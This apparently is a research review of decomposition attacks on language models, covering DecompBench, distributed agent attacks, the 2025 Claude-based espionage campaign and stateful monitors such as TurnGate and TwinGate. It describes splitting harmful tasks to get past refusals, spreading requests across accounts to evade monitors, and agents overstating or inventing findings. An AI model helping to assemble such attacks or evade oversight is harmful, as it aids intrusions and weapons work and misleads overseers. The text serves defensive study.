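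The most striking evidence that errors need not accumulate comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed after a few hundred moves at most. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free run of the whole sequence.

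Their system used a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right and k the required lead. If there is only one competing wrong answer, then

chance of accepting the right answer = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 95 per cent and the lead is three votes, each piece has a 99.985 per cent chance of being correct. All thirty pieces would then be correct 99.6 per cent of the time, instead of 21 per cent. This would take about 100 answers instead of 30, still far below the published rate limits.

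To use this method, Meyerson and colleagues had to define in advance what counted as a single step. Each move had one exact answer, so software could count the votes. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, so it fails if a model makes the same mistake every time. Votes are harder to count for laboratory advice, because two paragraphs can agree despite different wording, or look alike but differ in an important detail.

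Voting does not get past a filter either. If a strong model consistently refuses one essential piece, asking again produces more refusals and gives the provider more chances to notice. The puzzle shows that accumulated errors do not reliably prevent the completion of tasks whose steps are clearly defined and easy to check, such as some kinds of programming. It is much weaker evidence about projects where the hard part is deciding how to divide the work.

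### The Las Vegas case

On 1 January 2025, US soldier Matthew Livelsberger shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven bystanders had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and the county sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States.

Brown and colleagues open their paper with this case as an example of a harmful task split into harmless-looking questions. They note that Livelsberger asked about targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb.

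Other accounts describe more direct questions. According to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025), police said he also asked about explosives and what would set off certain types. TechSpot reported that he sent more than 17 questions within an hour, in plain English and without wording designed to get around the safeguards.

This looks like ordinary research, in which a person asks questions as a plan takes shape. Nothing in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT first refused a larger request or that Livelsberger split up his questions to avoid a refusal. But the public record is incomplete. Police recovered his chats and internet searches from a phone, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, but their investigation ended when the Defense Department classified his manifesto.

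ChatGPT probably gave the Las Vegas suspect little that he could not have found elsewhere. OpenAI said that the answers contained information already public on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal acts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect in the Cybertruck* (2025) also reported that most search methods would have turned up the same information, and that the questions still worked when someone tried them again. Neither account measures how much time ChatGPT saved him or whether it made him more confident.

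A stricter filter might have blocked the questions about setting off explosives, but it could hardly have blocked the one about fireworks law, which many people ask before a holiday. If a web search would have answered all of these questions, blocking any of them would have made little difference to the attack.

Brown and colleagues mention another case that fits decomposition better. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people had used its models to get jobs under false identities, getting help at each step of recruitment, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions. They may not have needed to split the work deliberately, because applying for a job already consists of separate tasks. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and the false identity doesn't have to appear in any request.

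## What changes when the model can act and not only answer?

In the experiments with split code and biology questions, a person or a weak model still had to collect the answers and join them. An agent can take over much of that work. It is a model with software tools that let it read and change files, run programs, query databases and send messages, and it keeps working on a task until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets Claude write and run programs on a customer's computer.

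### Work that carries over between steps

Suppose the student writing about canals gives an agent access to a folder. The student first asks for an outline, which the agent saves as a file. The student then asks for one part at a time, and the agent reads the file and adds each part to it. After ten requests, the folder contains a finished report. A 300-word cap would still limit how much the agent could add at a time, but the student wouldn't have to join the pieces.

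Because the file holds the work so far, the requests don't need to be in the same conversation. They could come from different accounts, or go to different models, as long as each agent can open the same folder.

When a model can act, the harmful whole may be a change to a system rather than a text. If someone uses an agent to alter a company's records in several steps, the harmful result is the altered database, and there is no final answer for a filter to check. The provider can see the commands its model issues and the files the model reads, so it sees more than it would if a chat user combined the answers themselves. But a per-request filter still checks only one step at a time.

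Agents can also test their own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again without waiting for a person.

### How DecompBench works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a test called DecompBench to measure how agents respond to split tasks, and describe it in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Its 253 harmful tasks take place in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. They cover eight categories:

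- data theft
- destruction of systems or data
- tampering with audits and evidence
- harassment of individuals
- unauthorised access
- financial crime
- social engineering, which means deceiving people into helping
- attacks through shared code

Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks.

The researchers set four criteria for the tasks. The whole task had to be harmful and require several steps that depend on one another. Each step had to look harmless alone, and the whole task had to be too difficult for a weak model that never refuses.

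To meet these criteria, the researchers began with task graphs, diagrams in which each point is a step and arrows lead from it to the steps that need its result. In a graph for a monthly sales report, one step might export the sales figures and another look up the exchange rate, with arrows from both to a step that converts the totals. The researchers drew 101 graphs by hand, each with a harmful goal. Software then filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. One language model rejected implausible combinations, another wrote the instructions, and the researchers checked every task.

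GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, split the tasks into 1,522 smaller requests, an average of six per task. Its input included the harmful task and a description of the workplace, which an attacker would have, but not the graph. Three separate filters checked each request on its own and rated about 97 per cent of them harmless. Even if each flagged request came from a different task, the flags would have affected only about a fifth of the tasks.

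Seven agents attempted each task both whole and split into pieces. When a task was split, the researchers cleared the conversation after every piece, as if the next had come from a new account, so only changes to the workplace carried over. An attempt fully succeeded if it passed every check on the outcome, such as whether a certain row had appeared in the database. Three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest.

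The table gives results in per cent. For split tasks, a refusal means that the agent declined at least one piece.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
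| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 per cent of the split ones. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8 per cent on the whole tasks to between 43 and 68 per cent on the split tasks.

The increase may not come entirely from avoiding refusals, because small steps are also easier to carry out. The study did not include harmless tasks of equal difficulty, which could have separated the two effects.

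Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that seldom refuses, gives a rough baseline for measuring how much other models would help someone misuse AI. Someone who had downloaded it could complete 32 per cent of the split tasks without any company's permission. GPT-5-mini would raise that by 36 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 by 11. The researchers' own baseline, a weaker Llama model with its refusals removed, completed none of the whole tasks, but they did not test it on the split ones.

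### Why split tasks still failed

Refusals contributed to only 3 to 32 per cent of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried the task and got something wrong. For four of the seven agents, the most common error was misusing a service, for example by sending a badly formed command. Others ran out of steps or produced a document too crude to be convincing.

The persistence that makes agents useful for composition also caused some errors. In one task, an agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value. Every later step relied on that value, and the agent reported success throughout. In 57 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failed attempts, the first error came in the final third of the sequence.

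DecompBench provides little evidence about how agents would manage a much longer project. If pieces failed independently, a 68 per cent success rate on six-piece tasks would imply about 94 per cent success on each piece and only about 15 per cent success on thirty-piece tasks. In the benchmark, however, success did not fall consistently as the number of pieces rose from three to nine, though the tasks differed between groups and only one had nine pieces.

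GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest commercial models in the test, refused split tasks most often and also completed fewer of them than their makers' smaller models. After reading records of the attempts, the researchers blamed overthinking. Refusals could account for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, since its success rate would have been 65 per cent if every refused task had succeeded. The same calculation gives Opus 5 57 per cent, well below the smaller Haiku's 68, so its lower success rate does not only reflect better safeguards.

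### From a simulated workplace to a real one

The researchers tested the smaller models three times but GLM-5.3 and the larger commercial models only once. A single run of 253 tasks has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Comparisons between agents with similar scores are therefore unreliable, but the margin is too small to explain a rise from zero to 43 per cent or more.

The simulation is a bigger obstacle to applying these figures elsewhere. The agents could already reach the services they needed, while an outsider would first have to break in. No security team was watching for strange changes or restoring altered records before the next step. Real companies also configure their systems in different ways, and an attacker's mistake could raise an alarm instead of only lowering a score.

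The choice of GPT-4o as the splitter could have pushed the results in the other direction. The model was two years old and wrote each list of requests in advance, so it could not respond when a step failed. A person or a newer model could read each result and change the plan.

### Strong helpers that see only fragments

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that does adapt. Several of them had also worked on the earlier study of misuse uplift. A weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised up to ten helpers running on the stronger GPT-5.2. The supervisor had the whole task. Each helper started in a fresh conversation and received only its own piece, which the supervisor presented as ordinary engineering work. The helpers' results went into a shared database, where the supervisor could combine them.

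The tasks were ten difficult exercises from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of them. With ten helpers, it solved 37 per cent when it disguised the pieces of work it gave them and 40 per cent when it did not. Dividing the work among up to 20 helpers lowered the rate to 20 per cent.

In a related test with 12 exercises, the supervisor worked through a single conversation with GPT-5.2. The supervisor solved 28 per cent when it followed a fixed plan and 64 per cent when it chose each request after seeing the previous result. DecompBench's fixed lists may therefore understate what an attacker who adapts could do.

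GPT-5.2 solved 44 per cent of those 12 exercises when it received them whole, so it evidently did not refuse them all. Splitting the work across conversations mainly helped the attacks avoid detection. An ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of the distributed ones. The distributed attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them.

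The one-in-five figure depends on the settings. In larger trials in the same paper, an attack counted as caught if any one of its requests was refused. Ordinary monitors caught 55 to 75 per cent of distributed attacks in those trials, at the false-alarm rates the researchers compared. The researchers then built a monitor that compares accounts.

The researchers also used only ten exercises and ran them only a few times. Each exercise had one correct answer, and the supervisor learned from a checking program when it had found that answer. Some parts of a real intrusion are as easy to check, such as whether a password works, but others are harder, such as deciding which stolen documents matter.

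The result also depends heavily on which weak model the attacker has. GLM-5, a more capable open model than gpt-oss-120b, solved 90 per cent of the ten exercises both alone and with disguised helpers. GPT-5.2 gave it no measurable uplift, just as GPT-5 had given none to Qwen3 235B on the biology questions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

By the time researchers published these tests, attackers had already used the approach against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in the middle of that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a few of the attempts succeeded.

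The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code. It divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The framework tracked progress and combined results across sessions, so the attackers could resume an operation days later without reconstructing what had happened.

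Besides decomposing the attack into smaller tasks, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, which Anthropic classes as a jailbreak. They probably needed this cover story because Claude helped coordinate the work as well as carry it out, and a coordinator has access to more of the plan than an agent with a single task.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In a shorter account published under the same title, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

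That account originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected it the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A few requests per second is a few hundred per minute, well within the rate limits Anthropic now publishes.

Anthropic says the cover story worked long enough to launch the campaign, but that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

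Claude's mistakes also held the attackers back. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Someone had to check every result, so combining the outputs still took some human work.

### What outside experts doubted

The report gave outsiders little to check. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that it lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations see whether the same attacker has targeted them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had shared such traces privately. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring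 everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated.

Several experts doubted that Claude had worked as independently as claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, described the campaign as a hybrid of AI and human direction and said that existing software could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI, also thought the account was probably overstated, but found the splitting of tasks plausible.

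Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. So the attackers supplied much of the structure that connected the pieces, as someone must in any decomposition attack. But once they had built the framework, they could use it against one target after another.

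The most important question for misuse uplift is which tasks AI accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that nobody outside Anthropic knew the answer. The framework relied mostly on freely available security software, so AI may mainly have saved the attackers labour. The case is good evidence that attackers split work among agents and got past request filters, but it does not show how many of the intrusions would have failed without Claude.

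A later analysis supports Anthropic's emphasis on coordination. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of groups with medium scores. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group differed in how it chained those techniques together. All three work for Anthropic, which designed the score and chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so this is not an independent check.

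### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, over the following year, every class of attacker the company investigated adopted the espionage group's method. Free software now reproduces much of the framework that the group had to build. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

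One group, probably based in Changsha, China, used a lead agent to divide work among many other agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session began with everything the earlier ones had collected. The group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and extracted student data from an education technology company.

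A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The group already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers. Banning its accounts could not undo the finished work, which included a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

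In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, a purpose that was not apparent from the quotes and supplier searches.

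## Can a provider catch the pattern by reading requests together?

A provider that read the Moscow procurement manager's requests together could link the routine quotes to the briefings that revealed their purpose. Stateful defences try to make these links automatically, within one conversation, one account or the traffic of all customers.

| Scope | What the provider stores | What triggers a review | What it misses |
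|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The conversation so far | Each new message or draft answer | Pieces requested in other conversations |
| One account | The account's most suspicious past requests | Each new request | Pieces requested from other accounts, or too harmless-looking to be kept |
| All traffic | Groups of similar requests, with the most suspicious examples | A suspicious request, or a group that collects enough of them | Pieces too different to be grouped, or sent to another provider |

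A wider scope captures more of a scattered attack, but it also brings in far more harmless requests that could cause false alarms.

### Monitors that follow a conversation

A sequential monitor is a model that rereads a conversation whenever a message arrives and judges what the requests would accomplish together. DecomposedHarm, released in 2025, is a set of tasks for testing such monitors. Its section on agents has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task is a list of 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests, with a label on the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

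In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned these lists into full conversations by having a model play the agent and simulate its tools. With false alarms capped at 10 per cent of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 per cent of the attacks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96 per cent. The first monitor probably did so well because the agent's messages often showed what it was doing.

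Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came at a useful time, after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the attack was complete. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The sequential monitor's first alarm fell within this period in at most 17 per cent of attacks. The best monitor, which picked out relevant quotations before scoring them, did so in 50 per cent. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early.

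An early alarm still stops the attack, but it is often triggered by preparation that a harmless user might also do. Some monitors designed to judge the agent's actions also reacted to requests that the agent refused. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

Another approach is to score each turn and stop the conversation when the running total gets too high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor of this kind caught only 12 per cent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 15 per cent of other conversations. As with OpenAI's tally of risky requests, the total stays low when every request looks harmless.

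### Checking the draft answer

The requests alone may not show whether a conversation has become dangerous, because that also depends on whether the model replied with generalities or with the crucial detail. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built TurnGate, a small monitor that reads the conversation and the model's draft answer before the user receives it. They trained it to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful task.

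The data were 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones used much of the same technical vocabulary, so a monitor could not tell the two apart just by flagging alarming words. The table gives results as percentages.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations allowed | Attacks blocked at the right answer | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
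| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Sequential monitor using Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |

Llama Guard, a widely used filter, missed almost everything even though it received the whole conversation. Storing earlier requests helps little if the model reading them recognises only explicit violations.

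The sequential monitors did much worse here than in the test by Pramod and colleagues. The monitors saw only the user's requests, and the attacks came from software that adapted its questions to the answers. The harmless conversations were also unusually hard to distinguish from attacks, so TurnGate would probably block fewer than 17 per cent of ordinary conversations.

TurnGate was less reliable on subjects missing from its training data. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50 per cent of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21 per cent when they trained it on cybersecurity. A provider would therefore need examples of each kind of harm it wanted to stop.

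Repeated attempts also weakened the defence. Against an attacker that could change course after a block, TurnGate held the success rate to 26 per cent in the first round of five attempts, but the rate rose to just under 68 per cent after five rounds. If a monitor keeps no record of blocked conversations, the attacker can start again each time as if nothing had been blocked. A record of the account would show a long series of failures.

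### Keeping an account's most suspicious requests

In their study of misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues tested two ways of keeping such a record. The simpler one stores as many of an account's latest requests as a classifier can read at once, which was fewer than 100. This worked well when half of the requests belonged to a harmful task, but failed when the pieces of the task were scattered among many ordinary requests, which pushed the earlier pieces out of the record.

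Their alternative uses a classifier to score every request in the account's history and keeps the 30 most suspicious in a buffer. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If it decides they are, the provider refuses the account's later requests.

Suppose an account has sent 400 requests, and one in 20 is a piece of a harmful task, or 20 in total. The latest 100 requests would include about five of those pieces. A buffer of 30 requests could hold all 20, provided they scored higher than most of the harmless requests.

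Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | AUC, judging single requests | AUC, judging users with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

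The larger model gained more, probably because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together. But even with an AUC of 0.86, a harmless user would look more suspicious than a harmful one about 14 per cent of the time. Mixing in more harmless requests also raised false alarms considerably for every classifier.

Brown and colleagues created the artificial users in this test by drawing between 10 and 400 requests from a pool for each one. The harmless requests were pieces of questions from WMDP, which cover the same sensitive subjects, so the task was harder than separating attackers from people who want recipes or help with spreadsheets. But the classifier that filled the buffer had trained on examples of the same attack, which a provider facing a new method would not have.

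A piece that looks entirely harmless gets a low score and may never enter the buffer. A better language model could not fix this, because pieces left out of the buffer never reach the model. The defence also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one account.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues later built a monitor for the distributed agent attacks described above, in which each helper received one disguised piece of the work. The monitor compares requests from all accounts and processes each new request in up to four steps.

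1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. Software compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster, or group of similar requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
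4. If there is enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious transcripts from the matching clusters and decides whether they are parts of one attack. It then allows or refuses the new request.

A request can reach the fourth step because its own score is high, though too low for an outright refusal, or because of other requests in its cluster. The monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, if the threshold for three requests were 1.2, scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 would trigger a review, although none would stand out alone. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to matching evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

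For each cluster, the provider stores the average embedding and a selection of suspicious transcripts. Comparing a request with these averages is much faster than comparing it with every past transcript, so about 99 per cent of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. The rest went to the reviewing model and took much longer.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents and repeated the test with five different samples of that traffic.

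| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (any request refused) | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.3% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85 per cent of attacks with about half as many false blocks as the ordinary monitor. It also cut the measured time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure treats missed attacks as detected at the end, so part of the gain may come from attacks that the ordinary monitor never caught.

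Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table's rows allow different rates of false blocks, so it does not show this clearly, but it does show detection getting harder. Catching about 85 per cent of attacks meant refusing something in roughly 3 per cent of harmless conversations when there were 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and in 4.3 per cent when there were 100. This is probably because more harmless requests end up in the same clusters as the attack, and some of them look suspicious too. On a real service, attacks are likely to be far rarer than one conversation in 100.

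### Attempts to break the all-traffic monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that an attack could end up spread across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous examples also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor draw evidence from several related clusters and remove duplicates.

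The exercise also showed that the monitor was useful against ordinary jailbreaks. People looking for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same idea, even after changing accounts, and these variations form a cluster. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that clustering stopped nearly all standard attacks of this kind, but not attacks adapted to it.

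Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task. Their method depends on the separate requests containing some trace of their common purpose.

### TwinGate and traffic without names

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence that uses no account data. It stores two embeddings of every request, along with the decision to allow or block it. One represents the ordinary meaning of the text. The other comes from a model trained to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful task, even if they are about different subjects, such as wiring and fertiliser.

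TwinGate first uses the ordinary embedding to check whether a new request is almost identical to an old one. If so, the new request receives the same decision, which keeps common harmless questions from being treated as a coordinated attack. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the second embedding to look for an earlier request with a similar purpose, and blocks the new request if it finds a close enough match. TwinGate is fast because no language model reads the requests together, and it handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors.

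The researchers considered DecomposedHarm too small to train such a system, and its 4,641 tasks came with no unrelated background requests, so they built a set of 3.62 million requests that included pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks. On tasks absent from the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average at the 2.65th piece, so an attacker would typically have received one or two answers before then.

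An attacker who is blocked from getting one piece may be able to do without it or ask in another way. But attacking software that kept trying succeeded only 9 per cent of the time against TwinGate, compared with about 99 per cent without a defence, because each failed attempt gave TwinGate another example to match. Attacks designed with knowledge of the system raised the rate to 18 per cent at most. Sun and colleagues chose these attacks themselves, so other attackers might find better ones.

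Memory limits how far back the system can look. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million requests, or about an hour's worth for a service receiving 1,700 a second. Sun and colleagues therefore merged similar old requests, and found that the system still performed well with room for only a quarter of the total. A large provider would still need to store a great deal of data, or accept that it could not connect requests sent months apart.

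### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and one of them is running a harmful campaign. A monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts, which seems very accurate. It will flag

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 innocent accounts

and, if it works, the harmful one. About 100 innocent accounts are flagged for each real one, so any given flagged account has only about a 1 per cent chance of being the right one. Catching every campaign would not improve this. To make the chance even, the provider would need a false alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, or one account in 100,000.

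Whether 100 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the provider does with the flagged accounts. A small team could read 101 accounts in a few days, but an automatic ban would shut out 100 innocent customers to stop one attacker. Many of those customers would be security researchers or biology students who need the same pieces of help as an attacker. At the same false alarm rate, a provider with 100 million accounts would have about 100,000 innocent accounts to review.

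A second check can help a lot if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If reviewers cleared 95 of the 100 innocent accounts and kept the harmful one flagged, one of the six remaining accounts would be harmful. The monitor by Brown and colleagues applies this principle by passing a small share of requests to a model that reads more evidence.

Linking accounts can also make a flag more likely to be correct. If 50 of the 100,000 accounts belonged to one campaign and the monitor flagged them all, a third of the flagged accounts would belong to it. A campaign that uses more accounts also leaves more connections for the provider to find.

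### What providers say they run

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe defences that go beyond single requests. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a two-stage monitor that covers every conversation. A fast classifier looks for biology or cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI also takes action against individual users.

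OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access to models with strong cybersecurity skills while it reviews suspicious activity that has passed certain thresholds. A temporary limit is sensible when many alarms are likely to be false, though it still interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company confirms misuse, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

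Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate agent sessions when it investigated the 2025 espionage campaign. In February 2026, after the first distillation campaigns it disclosed, the company said it had built classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting" systems to identify suspicious patterns of use. SecurityBrief Asia reported that these look for signs including coordinated activity across many accounts. Such systems can use clues outside the text of a request, such as the shared payment methods and synchronised traffic that exposed DeepSeek's accounts.

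OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a 2026 threat report, warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, as one Chinese influence operator did. OpenAI says this is one reason it publishes its findings, so that other companies can look for the rest of an operation in their own records.

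## What if the requests cannot be traced to one person?

A monitor can link requests that come from the same conversation or account, or that resemble each other. If a person uses several accounts, the provider may not know that they belong to the same person. Resemblance helps little if many other customers send similar requests every day.

When one party uses many identities, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. John Douceur showed in 2002 that, under realistic assumptions, a system can rule out such attacks only if a central authority vouches for identities (recounted in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026). An AI provider could act as that authority, but only by checking who its customers are.

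Some of the theory of stateful defences assumes that the defence already knows which requests belong together. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that a defence without memory cannot be both perfectly safe and helpful if the same request completes a harmful task in one conversation and serves an honest purpose in another. Remembering the last ten requests, or any other fixed number, does not solve this in general, because the revealing request may have come earlier. A defence that carries forward the relevant facts from the whole history can succeed under certain assumptions, although its memory may have to be enormous. But the paper treats coordinated attackers as a single attacker with a single history.

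Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Bowen Sun, the lead author, had also led the work on TwinGate.

### Linked requests and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group from an access coalition. A linkable group is all the requests a provider can connect through accounts, timing or other records. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives, such as one person with five accounts or five people who share a folder.

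Requests that a provider can link together may come from many separate coalitions of users. When a company builds an app on OpenAI's models without giving each user a separate identifier, OpenAI sees one customer, though the app may have thousands of users who have never met. The whole organisation can then lose access because of suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's guide for developers.

A coalition can also spread its requests across many linkable groups. Anthropic reported that the resellers behind the distillation campaigns used other companies' cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's API, so one operator could look like thousands of separate customers.

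Whether a decomposition attack succeeds depends on which answers users combine, but the provider can see only the requests and the links between them.

### Three requests with two explanations

Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three requests, each of which ordinary people also have reasons to send. Three accounts with no visible connection each send a different one. The accounts may belong to one person who combines the answers, or to a student, a network engineer and a hobbyist who never see each other's answers.

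| | One person with three accounts | Three strangers |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | A, B and C from separate accounts | A, B and C from separate accounts |
| If it answers all three | The person can complete the harmful task | Nobody can complete the task |
| If it refuses B | It stops the attack | It refuses a harmless request |

The wording, order and timing of the requests are the same in both cases, so a monitor must treat both cases the same way. If the monitor makes some decisions at random, it will refuse each request with the same probability in both cases.

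A better language model cannot solve this problem. Sun and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to anything the provider computes from the requests, including draft answers, suspicion scores and the model's internal activity, because these would also be the same in both cases. An output filter can still make an individual answer less useful, but it cannot reveal who holds the other two. The provider needs information from outside the requests, such as proof of identity, to find that out.

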